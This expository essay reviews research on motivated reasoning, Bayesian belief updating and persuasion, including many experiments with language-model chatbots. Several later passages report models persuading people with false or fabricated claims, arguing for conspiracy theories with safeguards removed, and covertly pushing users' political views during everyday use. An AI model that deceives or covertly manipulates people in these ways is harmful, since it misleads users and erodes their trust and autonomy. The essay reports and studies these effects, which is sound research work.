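The standard account of motivated reasoning, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals usually make people more careful. In a simulated murder trial, participants who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first, but only if they knew about this requirement before they saw the evidence. Extra care doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone were more likely to let irrelevant details sway them.

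Kunda argues that people with directional goals look for a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion they want only if they find one. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her good marks better than her bad ones and work out why her personality suits academic life, without noticing that she could have used other things she knows to make the opposite case. Kunda says that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that strong arguments can force them to accept conclusions they dislike.

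In a well-known 1992 demonstration by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, participants put saliva on a strip of paper to test themselves for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. Some thought the strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others thought it would change if they were ill. It was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom this was bad news watched the strip longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

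In other versions, Ditto and his colleagues told participants how often the test wrongly diagnosed healthy people. When the rate was high, people with a bad result used it to cast doubt on the test, while people with a good result gave it little weight. Participants with a bad result also listed more events in their medical history that might have interfered with the test, and the more events people listed, the lower their opinion of the test. In another of the 1992 experiments, as retold by the research blog Decision Science News, participants turned over cards with information about a student. Those who liked him kept turning cards in the hope of finding something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

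Mercier and Sperber point out that participants looked for reasons to doubt the test, so their response wasn't wishful thinking, and neither were the gamblers' excuses for their lost bets. Kunda's account is close to the argumentative theory because she says people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But she thinks they do this to satisfy themselves, while Mercier and Sperber think they are preparing for other people's challenges.

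Kunda also describes the main objection to research like this, which critics raised in the 1970s. They argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives, since people might draw flattering conclusions because they found them more plausible. The enzyme test shows how hard this is to rule out. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency and that the test is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone with a bad result has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result has a 99.4% chance of being healthy. So even a person indifferent to the result would have more reason to repeat the test after a bad result than after a good one.

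### The same report, different conclusions

Bayes' rule describes how someone who cares only about accuracy should respond to evidence. They multiply their odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, as the hunter did when he saw the fresh tracks.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a town's drinking water is safe. A sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that it is, and a believer thinks there is an 80% chance. An inspector then reports that the water is safe. Both people think there is a 50% chance that the inspector is competent and always right, and a 50% chance that the inspector's verdict is no better than a coin toss. On these assumptions, the inspector will report safe water 75% of the time if it is safe (0.5 + 0.25) and 25% of the time if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

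| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the water is safe, before the report | 20% | 80% |
| After the report | 43% | 92% |
| Belief that the inspector is competent, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| After the report | 29% | 62% |

The sceptic's odds that the water is safe rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the believer's rise from 4:1 to 12:1. Both think it more likely than before that the water is safe, but they still disagree. They now also disagree about the inspector. The report makes the inspector look less competent to the sceptic, who thought the water was probably unsafe, and more competent to the believer, who thought it was probably safe. Psychologists who measured only the last row would find biased assimilation, even though both people reasoned correctly.

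More reports would bring their views closer together, as long as the inspectors worked independently. After two more reports like the first, the sceptic would be at 87% and the believer at 99%.

A person who thinks a report is worthless should keep their current view. They should move away from its conclusion only if they think the report is *more* likely when that conclusion is false. Suppose the sceptic believes the water company arranges such reports mainly when it has something to hide, so that one is twice as likely if the water is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the sceptic's confidence that the water is safe falls from 20% to 11%. The believer, who trusts the inspector as before, rises from 80% to 92%. The gap between them grows from 60 points to 81, although they have read the same report and neither cares what the answer is.

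Rational polarisation occurs when people reasonably move further apart in response to the same evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, mention that voters can sensibly treat a politician's advice as a reason to do the opposite if they think the politician is well informed but has interests opposed to theirs. Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, make the more general point that evidence can rationally divide people with different background assumptions, since those assumptions determine how much the evidence counts.

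The sceptic may still be wrong about the water company. Bayes' rule takes people's trust in a source as given, but that trust may be foolish or the result of earlier motivated reasoning. People who process evidence without bias towards a conclusion can also end up with bad beliefs. Druckman and McGrath cite research in which people believed more strongly in climate change on unusually warm days, and were less convinced that scientists agree about it after watching a video about a climate conspiracy. Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly to the video. These people were too easily impressed, rather than unwilling to learn.

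### Why the classic experiments can't tell

Much of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning comes from two experimental designs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) call them outcome switching and party cues in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In outcome-switching studies, such as the death-penalty experiment, researchers describe the same method but switch the reported result. In party-cue studies, they attribute the same information to one party or the other.

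Researchers decide at random who sees which version, so the experiments show that something about the unwelcome version lowered people's ratings, but not what it was. Switching a study's result to count against the death penalty makes it less welcome to supporters, but also less plausible given what they already believe. Switching the party behind a policy changes which politicians people would be agreeing with, but also gives them evidence about the policy's quality if they think their own party usually has better policies.

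Druckman and McGrath find the same ambiguity throughout research on climate change. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have resisted the message because it was unwelcome, or because they already distrusted climate scientists. A more credible messenger could help with distrust but would do little about a wish for the facts to be different. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning about the climate.

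### Separating wishes from expectations

Researchers can get round the problem by studying people who want one thing and expect another. Before the 2016 American election, many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win. In an experiment that PsyPost reports, Tappin and his colleagues showed voters a fictional poll and measured how far it changed their expectations. Supporters of both candidates gave more weight to polls that had their own candidate winning. Most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win did not give extra weight to polls that had her winning. Prior belief can't explain this, because these voters trusted the more surprising poll.

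Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment that removes the effect of prior beliefs. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime under Barack Obama and the effect of refugees on violent crime. For each question, they gave a number that they thought the right answer was equally likely to be above or below. They were then told either that the answer was above that number or that it was below it. This message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they judged how likely the source was to be the truthful one.

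Someone who has just said that "above" and "below" are equally likely has no reason to trust the source more or less after either message. In the drinking water example, this person would have started at 50%, and the report would not have changed their trust in the inspector. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The bias was clear on eight of the nine political topics and stronger among committed partisans. Ratings on neutral topics fell between the two, and a second experiment a year later gave the same result.

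Participants put more trust in false messages that moved them further from the right answer than in true messages that would have corrected them. Thaler's explanation is that people who lean towards a conclusion have already erred in that direction, so the truth tends to be unwelcome. The messages also made people's answers more polarised, even though the messages contained no information.

This is strong evidence that motives distort how people judge what they hear, but the distortion is modest. If trust averages 50%, a 9-point gap means about 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. People are then treating the welcomeness of a message as if it were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (0.545/0.455). An argument with a ratio of 3 would easily outweigh it. Unlike ordinary news, the messages also gave no reasons, and participants had no other information to judge them by,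 so a small preference could affect their judgments more.

Wanting something to be true is apparently not enough to cause motivated reasoning. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applied Thaler's method to questions about topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everybody hopes for the same answer. People trusted good news on these topics no more than bad news.

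### Are clever people better at fooling themselves?

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, suggests that politics might be different because people weigh evidence in ways that keep them in line with the groups they depend on. He calls this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on crime or the weather, but someone with the wrong opinion can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. Kahan therefore thinks that weighing evidence this way can be rational for each person, even if it is bad for everyone together. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups that matter to people, but he doesn't think many people define themselves by their ideology.

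If Kahan is right, people who are good with evidence may also be good at interpreting it to fit their views. In 2017 he, Ellen Peters and two colleagues reported a test of this with 1,111 Americans. Some saw a table of results from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better (223/298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107/128). The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is much the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For some people, the researchers also switched the column headings, so that patients who used the cream, or cities with the ban, had the better results.

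More numerate people did better on the skin-cream problem, but on the gun-ban problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun-ban problem right when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people do the calculation when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and otherwise accept the obvious answer. In Dawson's earlier card task, people similarly found the cards that could disprove a rule when they wanted it to be false.

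Later work doesn't support the claim that intelligence makes political bias worse, though journalists and researchers often cite the study as proof of it. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with strict criteria fixed in advance, and found no good evidence for motivated numeracy. People gave answers that suited their ideology, but in some of the data numeracy made no difference to this bias, and in the rest only the most numerate showed it. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numeracy and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

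*Bayesian or biased?* calculated what each participant should have believed after seeing some political evidence. Analytic thinkers, who do well on problems like the bat and ball, ended up closer to this benchmark than other people, and there was little sign that they were more biased towards their own party. The original experiment also relied on outcome switching, which makes it hard to separate political bias from the effect of prior beliefs. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans work might check the arithmetic more carefully when a table seems to show that they don't. The safest conclusion is that politics affects how people read such tables, while skill with numbers doesn't reliably make this better or worse. Stanovich and his colleagues found a similar pattern for intelligence and myside bias.

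### Moving in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock brings together many randomised experiments in which people with opposed views read or watched the same political message. Republicans and Democrats usually moved in the direction of the message by similar amounts, as did people who started for and against a policy. The changes were small, and the opposing groups remained about as far apart as before.

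The water example shows how the same evidence can move two people in the same direction and still leave them disagreeing. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the sceptic would go from 20% to 23.1% and the believer from 80% to 82.8%. These shifts are almost the same size, so someone who looked only at the gap between the two could easily conclude that neither had listened. With a ratio of 3, the sceptic would move by 23 points and the believer by 12, so the shifts are similar mainly when the evidence is weak, as it usually is in a short message.

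Parallel movement is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans generally defend their beliefs by rejecting whatever threatens them. It doesn't prove that people follow Bayes' rule, though, because a group that moved half as far as it should have would still move in the right direction. In a 2023 experiment with 24 policy issues, Tappin and colleagues told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the position a message argued for. The leader's view often influenced people more than the message did, but the message persuaded them about as much as it did when they weren't told the leader's view, as if they had just added up two pieces of information.

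Most of these messages were polite and concerned policies that people may not have cared about deeply. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political psychologist, describes experiments that aimed counterarguments at the issue each participant cared about most. Mild counterarguments weakened even these attitudes, but vitriolic ones polarised people. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) makes a similar distinction, and concludes that earlier research doesn't justify claims that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. An insult gives people both a reason to distrust the speaker and a motive to hit back, so we can't tell from hostility alone which of the two makes them hold their views more firmly.

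### What difference does arguing make?

On the Bayesian account, someone who has to argue for a policy has learned nothing about whether the policy is good, so having to argue for it shouldn't change how they read the evidence. On the identity-protective account, their reading should depend mainly on which group they associate with the conclusion. The argumentative theory predicts that people will be most biased when they expect to argue for a side, even one they have no attachment to.

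*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It relies on Bayes' rule giving the same answer in whatever order the evidence arrives, because multiplying odds by 3 and then 2 is the same as multiplying by 2 and then 3. If learning one thing first makes people treat the rest differently, they are doing something other than Bayesian updating.

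In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Each participant saw a reason for or against a proposal and a list of politicians that made it look like their own party's policy or the other's. Some saw the list first. A favourable reason raised support by about 5 percentage points compared with an unfavourable one, and their own party's endorsement raised it by about 12 compared with the other party's. Participants also rated reasons that matched their own opinion as about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, which many earlier researchers would have taken as evidence of motivated reasoning. But the order in which participants saw the reason and the list made no difference. If party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have had more influence when it came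 first. The results rule out all but a very small effect of this kind.

The second experiment used three of these proposals and left out the parties. Participants wrote an argument for or against each one, with a bonus if it was more persuasive than somebody else's. Half the time they learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and half the time afterwards. People who argued in favour ended up more supportive than people who argued against, by about 7 points when they learned their side after reading and nearly 12 points when they learned it before. When people knew their side beforehand, their opinions were already drifting towards it as they read, and this seems to account for about half of the extra effect.

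Little and Nunnari conclude that people may reason in a motivated way about politics mainly when they are in an argumentative frame of mind. Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict this, but the other two accounts would not. The conclusion also fits a 1995 experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students act as the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

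The first experiment used fairly neutral ballot proposals, so it provides little evidence about guns or abortion. Another reason for caution is that participants who knew their side early had longer to think about what they would write. They might also have remembered useful points better, although the memory tests didn't clearly show this.

Research on real debaters fits the theory less well. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues studied international competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. Speakers came to think that the facts favoured their side, as the theory suggests, but an hour of listening to the opposing arguments didn't undo this. It should have if people judge other people's arguments fairly. However, competitive debaters have to listen for points to rebut, so they may be an extreme case.

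Thaler's results fit the identity-protective account better. His participants judged messages in private and didn't have to argue with anyone, but they were still biased towards their party. Mercier and Sperber can answer that people expect to defend their political opinions sooner or later. This would also explain why nobody was biased about infant mortality, which few people argue about. But Kahan can explain that result equally well, since no party is in favour of infant mortality.

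The fake enzyme test is another awkward case for the argumentative theory, because few people have to persuade others that their enzymes are normal. Mercier and Sperber reply that having the test at all puts a person's health in question. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an internet forum post, raises the broader objection that people often make excuses when an apology would plainly be better received. If reasoning evolved to help people deal with others, it is strange that they use it so badly. Mercier and Sperber could say that a habit can be useful overall and still sometimes fail, but they would need to show that excuses work often enough to outweigh the embarrassment.

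In a murder-trial study that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their verdict were *less* biased. Mercier and Sperber predict more bias once a person has stated an opinion, and cite research that supports this. Both findings could hold if people prepare for objections from any direction until they commit to a view, and then prepare only to defend it. That is plausible, but it means that expecting to argue can make people either more careful or more biased, and the theory has to predict which.

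An experiment could separate the accounts by changing whom people expect to talk to. Participants with a settled political opinion would read the same mixed evidence after learning that they would discuss it with an opponent, an ally, or nobody. If bias comes from prior beliefs alone, it should be the same in all three groups. If people are protecting their standing with their own side, it should be strong before meeting an ally, who might think less of them for wavering. Mercier and Sperber would expect it to be strongest in people about to face an opponent.

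## When do facts and arguments change minds?

The argumentative theory suggests that a speaker should start from premises the listener accepts, show that they lead to the conclusion, and answer the objections this listener actually has. Letting the listener talk is the easiest way to learn those objections, which favours dialogue over one-way messages. Mercier adds that dialogue works only if both people gain something from being right, because a listener who would lose by conceding has a reason not to concede.

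The advice to start from shared premises and answer people's real objections doesn't depend on why reasoning evolved. Someone who thought that people simply follow Bayes' rule would recommend the same things. If the advice works, people must respond to arguments, as the argumentative theory requires, but this doesn't show what reasoning evolved to do.

### One-way messages and dialogue

In his 2016 review, Mercier notes that messages in favour of flu vaccination had largely failed, whereas discussions with experts significantly increased support for vaccination. This comparison is weak because the results come from separate studies, and because an expert brings authority and knowledge as well as a chance for people to reply.

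Sacha Altay, Mercier and several colleagues later made a fairer comparison, using a chatbot that offered prewritten answers to common objections to genetically modified food. Telling people that scientists consider this food safe improved their attitudes, and answering the objections improved them much more. But attitudes improved no more among people who used the chatbot to pick the objections that interested them than among people who saw all the answers at once. In another experiment, 701 French people either read a short text or spent a few minutes with a chatbot that answered questions about Covid-19 vaccines. Those who used the chatbot became more favourable to the vaccines and somewhat more willing to get one. Since the short text did not contain the same answers, the experiment can't show whether the interaction helped.

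A language model can answer whatever objection a person raises. In a study published in Science in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. Later effects have generally been smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials with an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the 2024 study's two experiments.

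*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how much the conversation itself matters. Some of its 903 participants had a dialogue of this kind, while others received a single message that the model wrote in reply to their stated reasons. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message, and 1.4 among people who talked to the model about something else.

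Two other teams compared dialogue with less personal, one-way messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered British political issues. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) had 472 participants recruited in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 recruited after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The table shows the effect of each one-way message as a share of the dialogue's effect.

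| Subject | One-way message | Share of the dialogue's effect |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the participant named | A reply to the participant's own reasons | 79% |
| British political issues | A 200-word argument | 66% to 71% |
| Conspiracy theories about the Trump shooting | A list of the known facts | 19% |
| Conspiracy theories about the Kirk murder | A list of the known facts | 13% |

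These figures are rough. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%. But the lists did so much worse than the other messages that the difference probably isn't due to chance. With a list of facts, readers have to work out for themselves how the facts bear on their theory, which an argument would explain. Answering a person's reasons also seems to matter more than letting the person reply, as Altay and Mercier found with genetically modified food. The dialogues were longer than the one-way messages, so some of their remaining advantage may come from the extra material.

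During the Trump experiment, hardly anything was known about the gunman. The model's replies relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often included advice to be cautious until more was known. Belief still fell by 7 points more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject. Apparently, people can respond to the point that their theory lacks support, even when nobody can offer a proven alternative.

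### Facts, rapport and the source

Besides presenting evidence, a chatbot is polite and patient, and people may think it neutral. Costello and colleagues changed such features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
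| The model's replies were half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Rapport seems to matter little, because the models meant to inform did much less to build it and were just as persuasive. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so warmth and apparent neutrality may still contribute something. The last version removed sources and reasoning as well as facts, and the model instead used analogies or asked people to think about the victims of 9/11. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and argument together account for most of the effect, but not how much each contributes.

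People might also defer to a machine because they think it is impartial. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert, but everyone talked to a language model. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by 5. In the group that expected an expert, 45% later wrote comments showing that they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite, not because of, being seen as AI.

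Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that trust still matters. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, although the conversation lowered belief by about 11 points even among those with fairly low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report that chatbots also persuade less when people think they are politically biased. This makes sense if listeners are vigilant, since they can't check most of a model's facts during a conversation.

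These experiments are a poor test of Mercier's condition that both sides must gain from being right, because participants gave their ratings in private and lost nothing by changing their minds. But the results suggest that people can learn from someone they regard as an opponent, since expecting a debate made no detectable difference.

### Values, stories and canvassers

Mercier bases his advice to start from the listener's premises partly on evidence that political arguments work better when they appeal to the audience's core values. In one experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness.

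Language models gain no such advantage from appealing to values. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly instructed models to use different strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than those given only the basic instruction. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added less than half a point on average. Shared premises can still matter, because people reveal what they accept as they talk, so the model may not need that information beforehand, and people on both sides can accept a well-established fact as a premise.

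Research on door-to-door canvassing seems to show the opposite. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes made voters in Miami less prejudiced against transgender people for at least three months. The method, now called deep canvassing, relies on personal stories. Canvassers ask voters about times when other people judged them, describe similar experiences of their own, and listen without criticising.

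Kalla and Broockman later ran three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In one, canvassers who used only arguments about unauthorised immigrants had no effect on voters' attitudes. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories with voters, which slightly improved attitudes (by 0.08 standard deviations) for at least four months.

The theory can accommodate this result, since a story about an immigrant is also information about immigrants, and a voter who remembers being judged unfairly gives the canvasser a premise to build on. But nobody would have predicted from the theory that arguments would have no effect without stories. Prejudice may depend less on reasons than opinions about policy do. Canvassers also have to keep the attention of people who never agreed to take part in a study.

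Stories have no clear advantage over facts in written conversations about policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models, champion debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public persuaded a total of 6,923 people. Humans who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points and the canvassers by 5.9, even though the best performers could win £1,000.

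The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held them to the debaters' pace and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A longer list of claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, who is then persuaded by the argument itself. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the arguments.

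### Persuasive arguments can be false

In the larger British study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o gave mainly information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, because a model told to fabricate evidence was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction.

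Listeners mostly failed to notice false claims. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and how much listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up.

Arguments for a conspiracy theory can be about as persuasive as arguments against it, which is not what we would expect if true conclusions were easier to support. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a model without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the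 arguments for the theories as stronger, although 27% of the claims in them were false, compared with 12% of those in the arguments against. Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects.

The truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. After the model corrected its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In a version where the model had to use accurate information, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

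These results cast some doubt on the claim that listeners are demanding. Listeners can rarely check a claim about the temperature of burning steel during a conversation. When they can't check, an argument is good evidence only if speakers have trouble producing one for a false claim, as in the example of the two hunters. A language model that will invent evidence can always produce an argument, so the listener learns nothing from the fact that it has one. Human liars are probably more constrained, because they have to make up evidence on the spot and may meet the listener again.

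### From beliefs to votes and actions

Correcting a belief may change little else. In an experiment Nyhan and Reifler published in 2015, Americans who read a correction of the myth that flu vaccines cause flu believed it less. But the correction didn't make people more willing to get vaccinated, and it made those most worried about side effects less willing. In Nyhan's experiment with Wood and Porter, correcting Trump's claim about crime didn't change his supporters' opinion of him. Oscar Barrera and colleagues tested fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's claims about immigration on 2,480 French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign. The fact-checks improved voters' knowledge but didn't reduce their support for her.

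Voters can reasonably accept a correction and barely change their opinion of a candidate. If that opinion is the average of 20 considerations, each scored out of ten, a correction that lowers one score by five points lowers the average by only a quarter of a point. Voters may also have supported the candidate first and picked up the false claim later to justify their choice, in which case refuting it removes nothing their support depended on.

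Getting people to act may take something other than facts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models ask people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Models that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. They raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for models that could combine several strategies, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan what they would do. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not previously supported the petition, while the gain in signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

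A single conversation may therefore win over an opponent who then takes no action, or move a supporter to act without changing their opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across models and strategies between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. But they could compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

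Changes in political opinion also fade. In the larger British study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations with a model or a human. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be zero. The effects of the 2024 conspiracy conversations faded less, at least over two months. This might be because people hear new arguments about taxes and immigration every week but seldom hear any about the moon landings.

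Evidence is mixed on whether a changed belief affects how people interpret later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the model were less likely than others to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But when Costello and colleagues questioned 872 people from the Kirk experiment about a later attack on a church in Michigan, the earlier conversation had not affected their suspicions about it.

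### Who gets a hearing?

In nearly all the chatbot experiments, researchers paid people to pay attention to an argument. Outside the laboratory, most arguments never get that attention. In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes criticises John Stuart Mill's view that wrong opinions gradually give way to facts and arguments when people can discuss them freely. She divides an exchange into three stages. First, a speaker has to compete with others for a person's attention. The person then decides whether the speaker is worth engaging with, based mostly on trust and expertise. The person considers the argument only after these two stages.

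On this account, a good argument can fail because its audience never hears it or has already dismissed whoever is making it. People with little power or status have particular trouble getting a hearing, even when their arguments are good. Dutilh Novaes accepts that arguments can change minds under favourable conditions, as they do among mathematicians. Her pessimism rests partly on the claim that people often become more convinced of their views when they meet opposing arguments, but later research has found that this is rare. Her main point does not depend on that claim, because people who fairly assess the arguments they consider may still consider very few.

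Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people aren't paid to discuss a particular subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had one conversation openly devoted to basic income.

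Four in ten people given the arguing version never saw it mention basic income. The researchers estimate that this version increased the share of people who saw its arguments by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). Lack of exposure therefore explains a halving of the effect, but the actual effect was only about a fifth of 0.18. The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation, and they came up while people were trying to do something else. Some had also had weeks to fade. People given the arguing version were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, so a company that made its chatbot argue harder might lose users.

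A shortage of good arguments could also explain why some false beliefs last. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, 23% of people who began on the believing side of the scale ended the full dialogue on the other side. Those who said they had often heard arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as the rest. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing, and rarely get it. Few humans know enough about every conspiracy theory to provide it.

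Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* argues instead that mass persuasion mostly fails because people are hard to fool. Propaganda, advertising and election campaigns seldom have the trust or the good arguments needed to overcome listeners' epistemic vigilance. According to Mercier, Nazi propaganda worked mainly on people who were already antisemitic. His view fits Kalla and Broockman's review of 49 field experiments, which estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections is zero. Mercier thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good advice, for instance about vaccines, than by accepting bad advice.

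False rumours spread, but Mercier argues that most people who accept them do little about it. Many Americans said they believed that leading Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free them, while other believers left bad reviews online. On this view, such beliefs are reflective, meaning that they guide little of what people do. People often hold them because the beliefs justify something they already felt.

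Dutilh Novaes and Mercier can both be right, since a message may fail to reach most people and then fail to convince those it does reach. They disagree more about what happens once a person is listening. The experiments with lying chatbots are a problem for Mercier, because a few minutes of invented evidence persuaded many people who had been unsure. He could reply that these participants risked nothing by believing it, and they were more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the four models.

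## How can science succeed if scientists argue for their own side?

Scientists learn to test ideas against evidence, but they also have their own theories to defend, and they judge one another's work for journals. In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether reviewers are fair to results they dislike. He sent 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology a short paper describing an experiment he had made up. The experiment was on whether children lose interest in an activity after being rewarded for it. Critics of behaviourism thought they do, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

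Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported the behaviourists. For others, Mahoney swapped the data and labels of two curves on the graph so that the results supported the critics. Another group received no results and heard that the editor would assess them later. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) reported these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

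| | Results supported behaviourism | No results | Results opposed behaviourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
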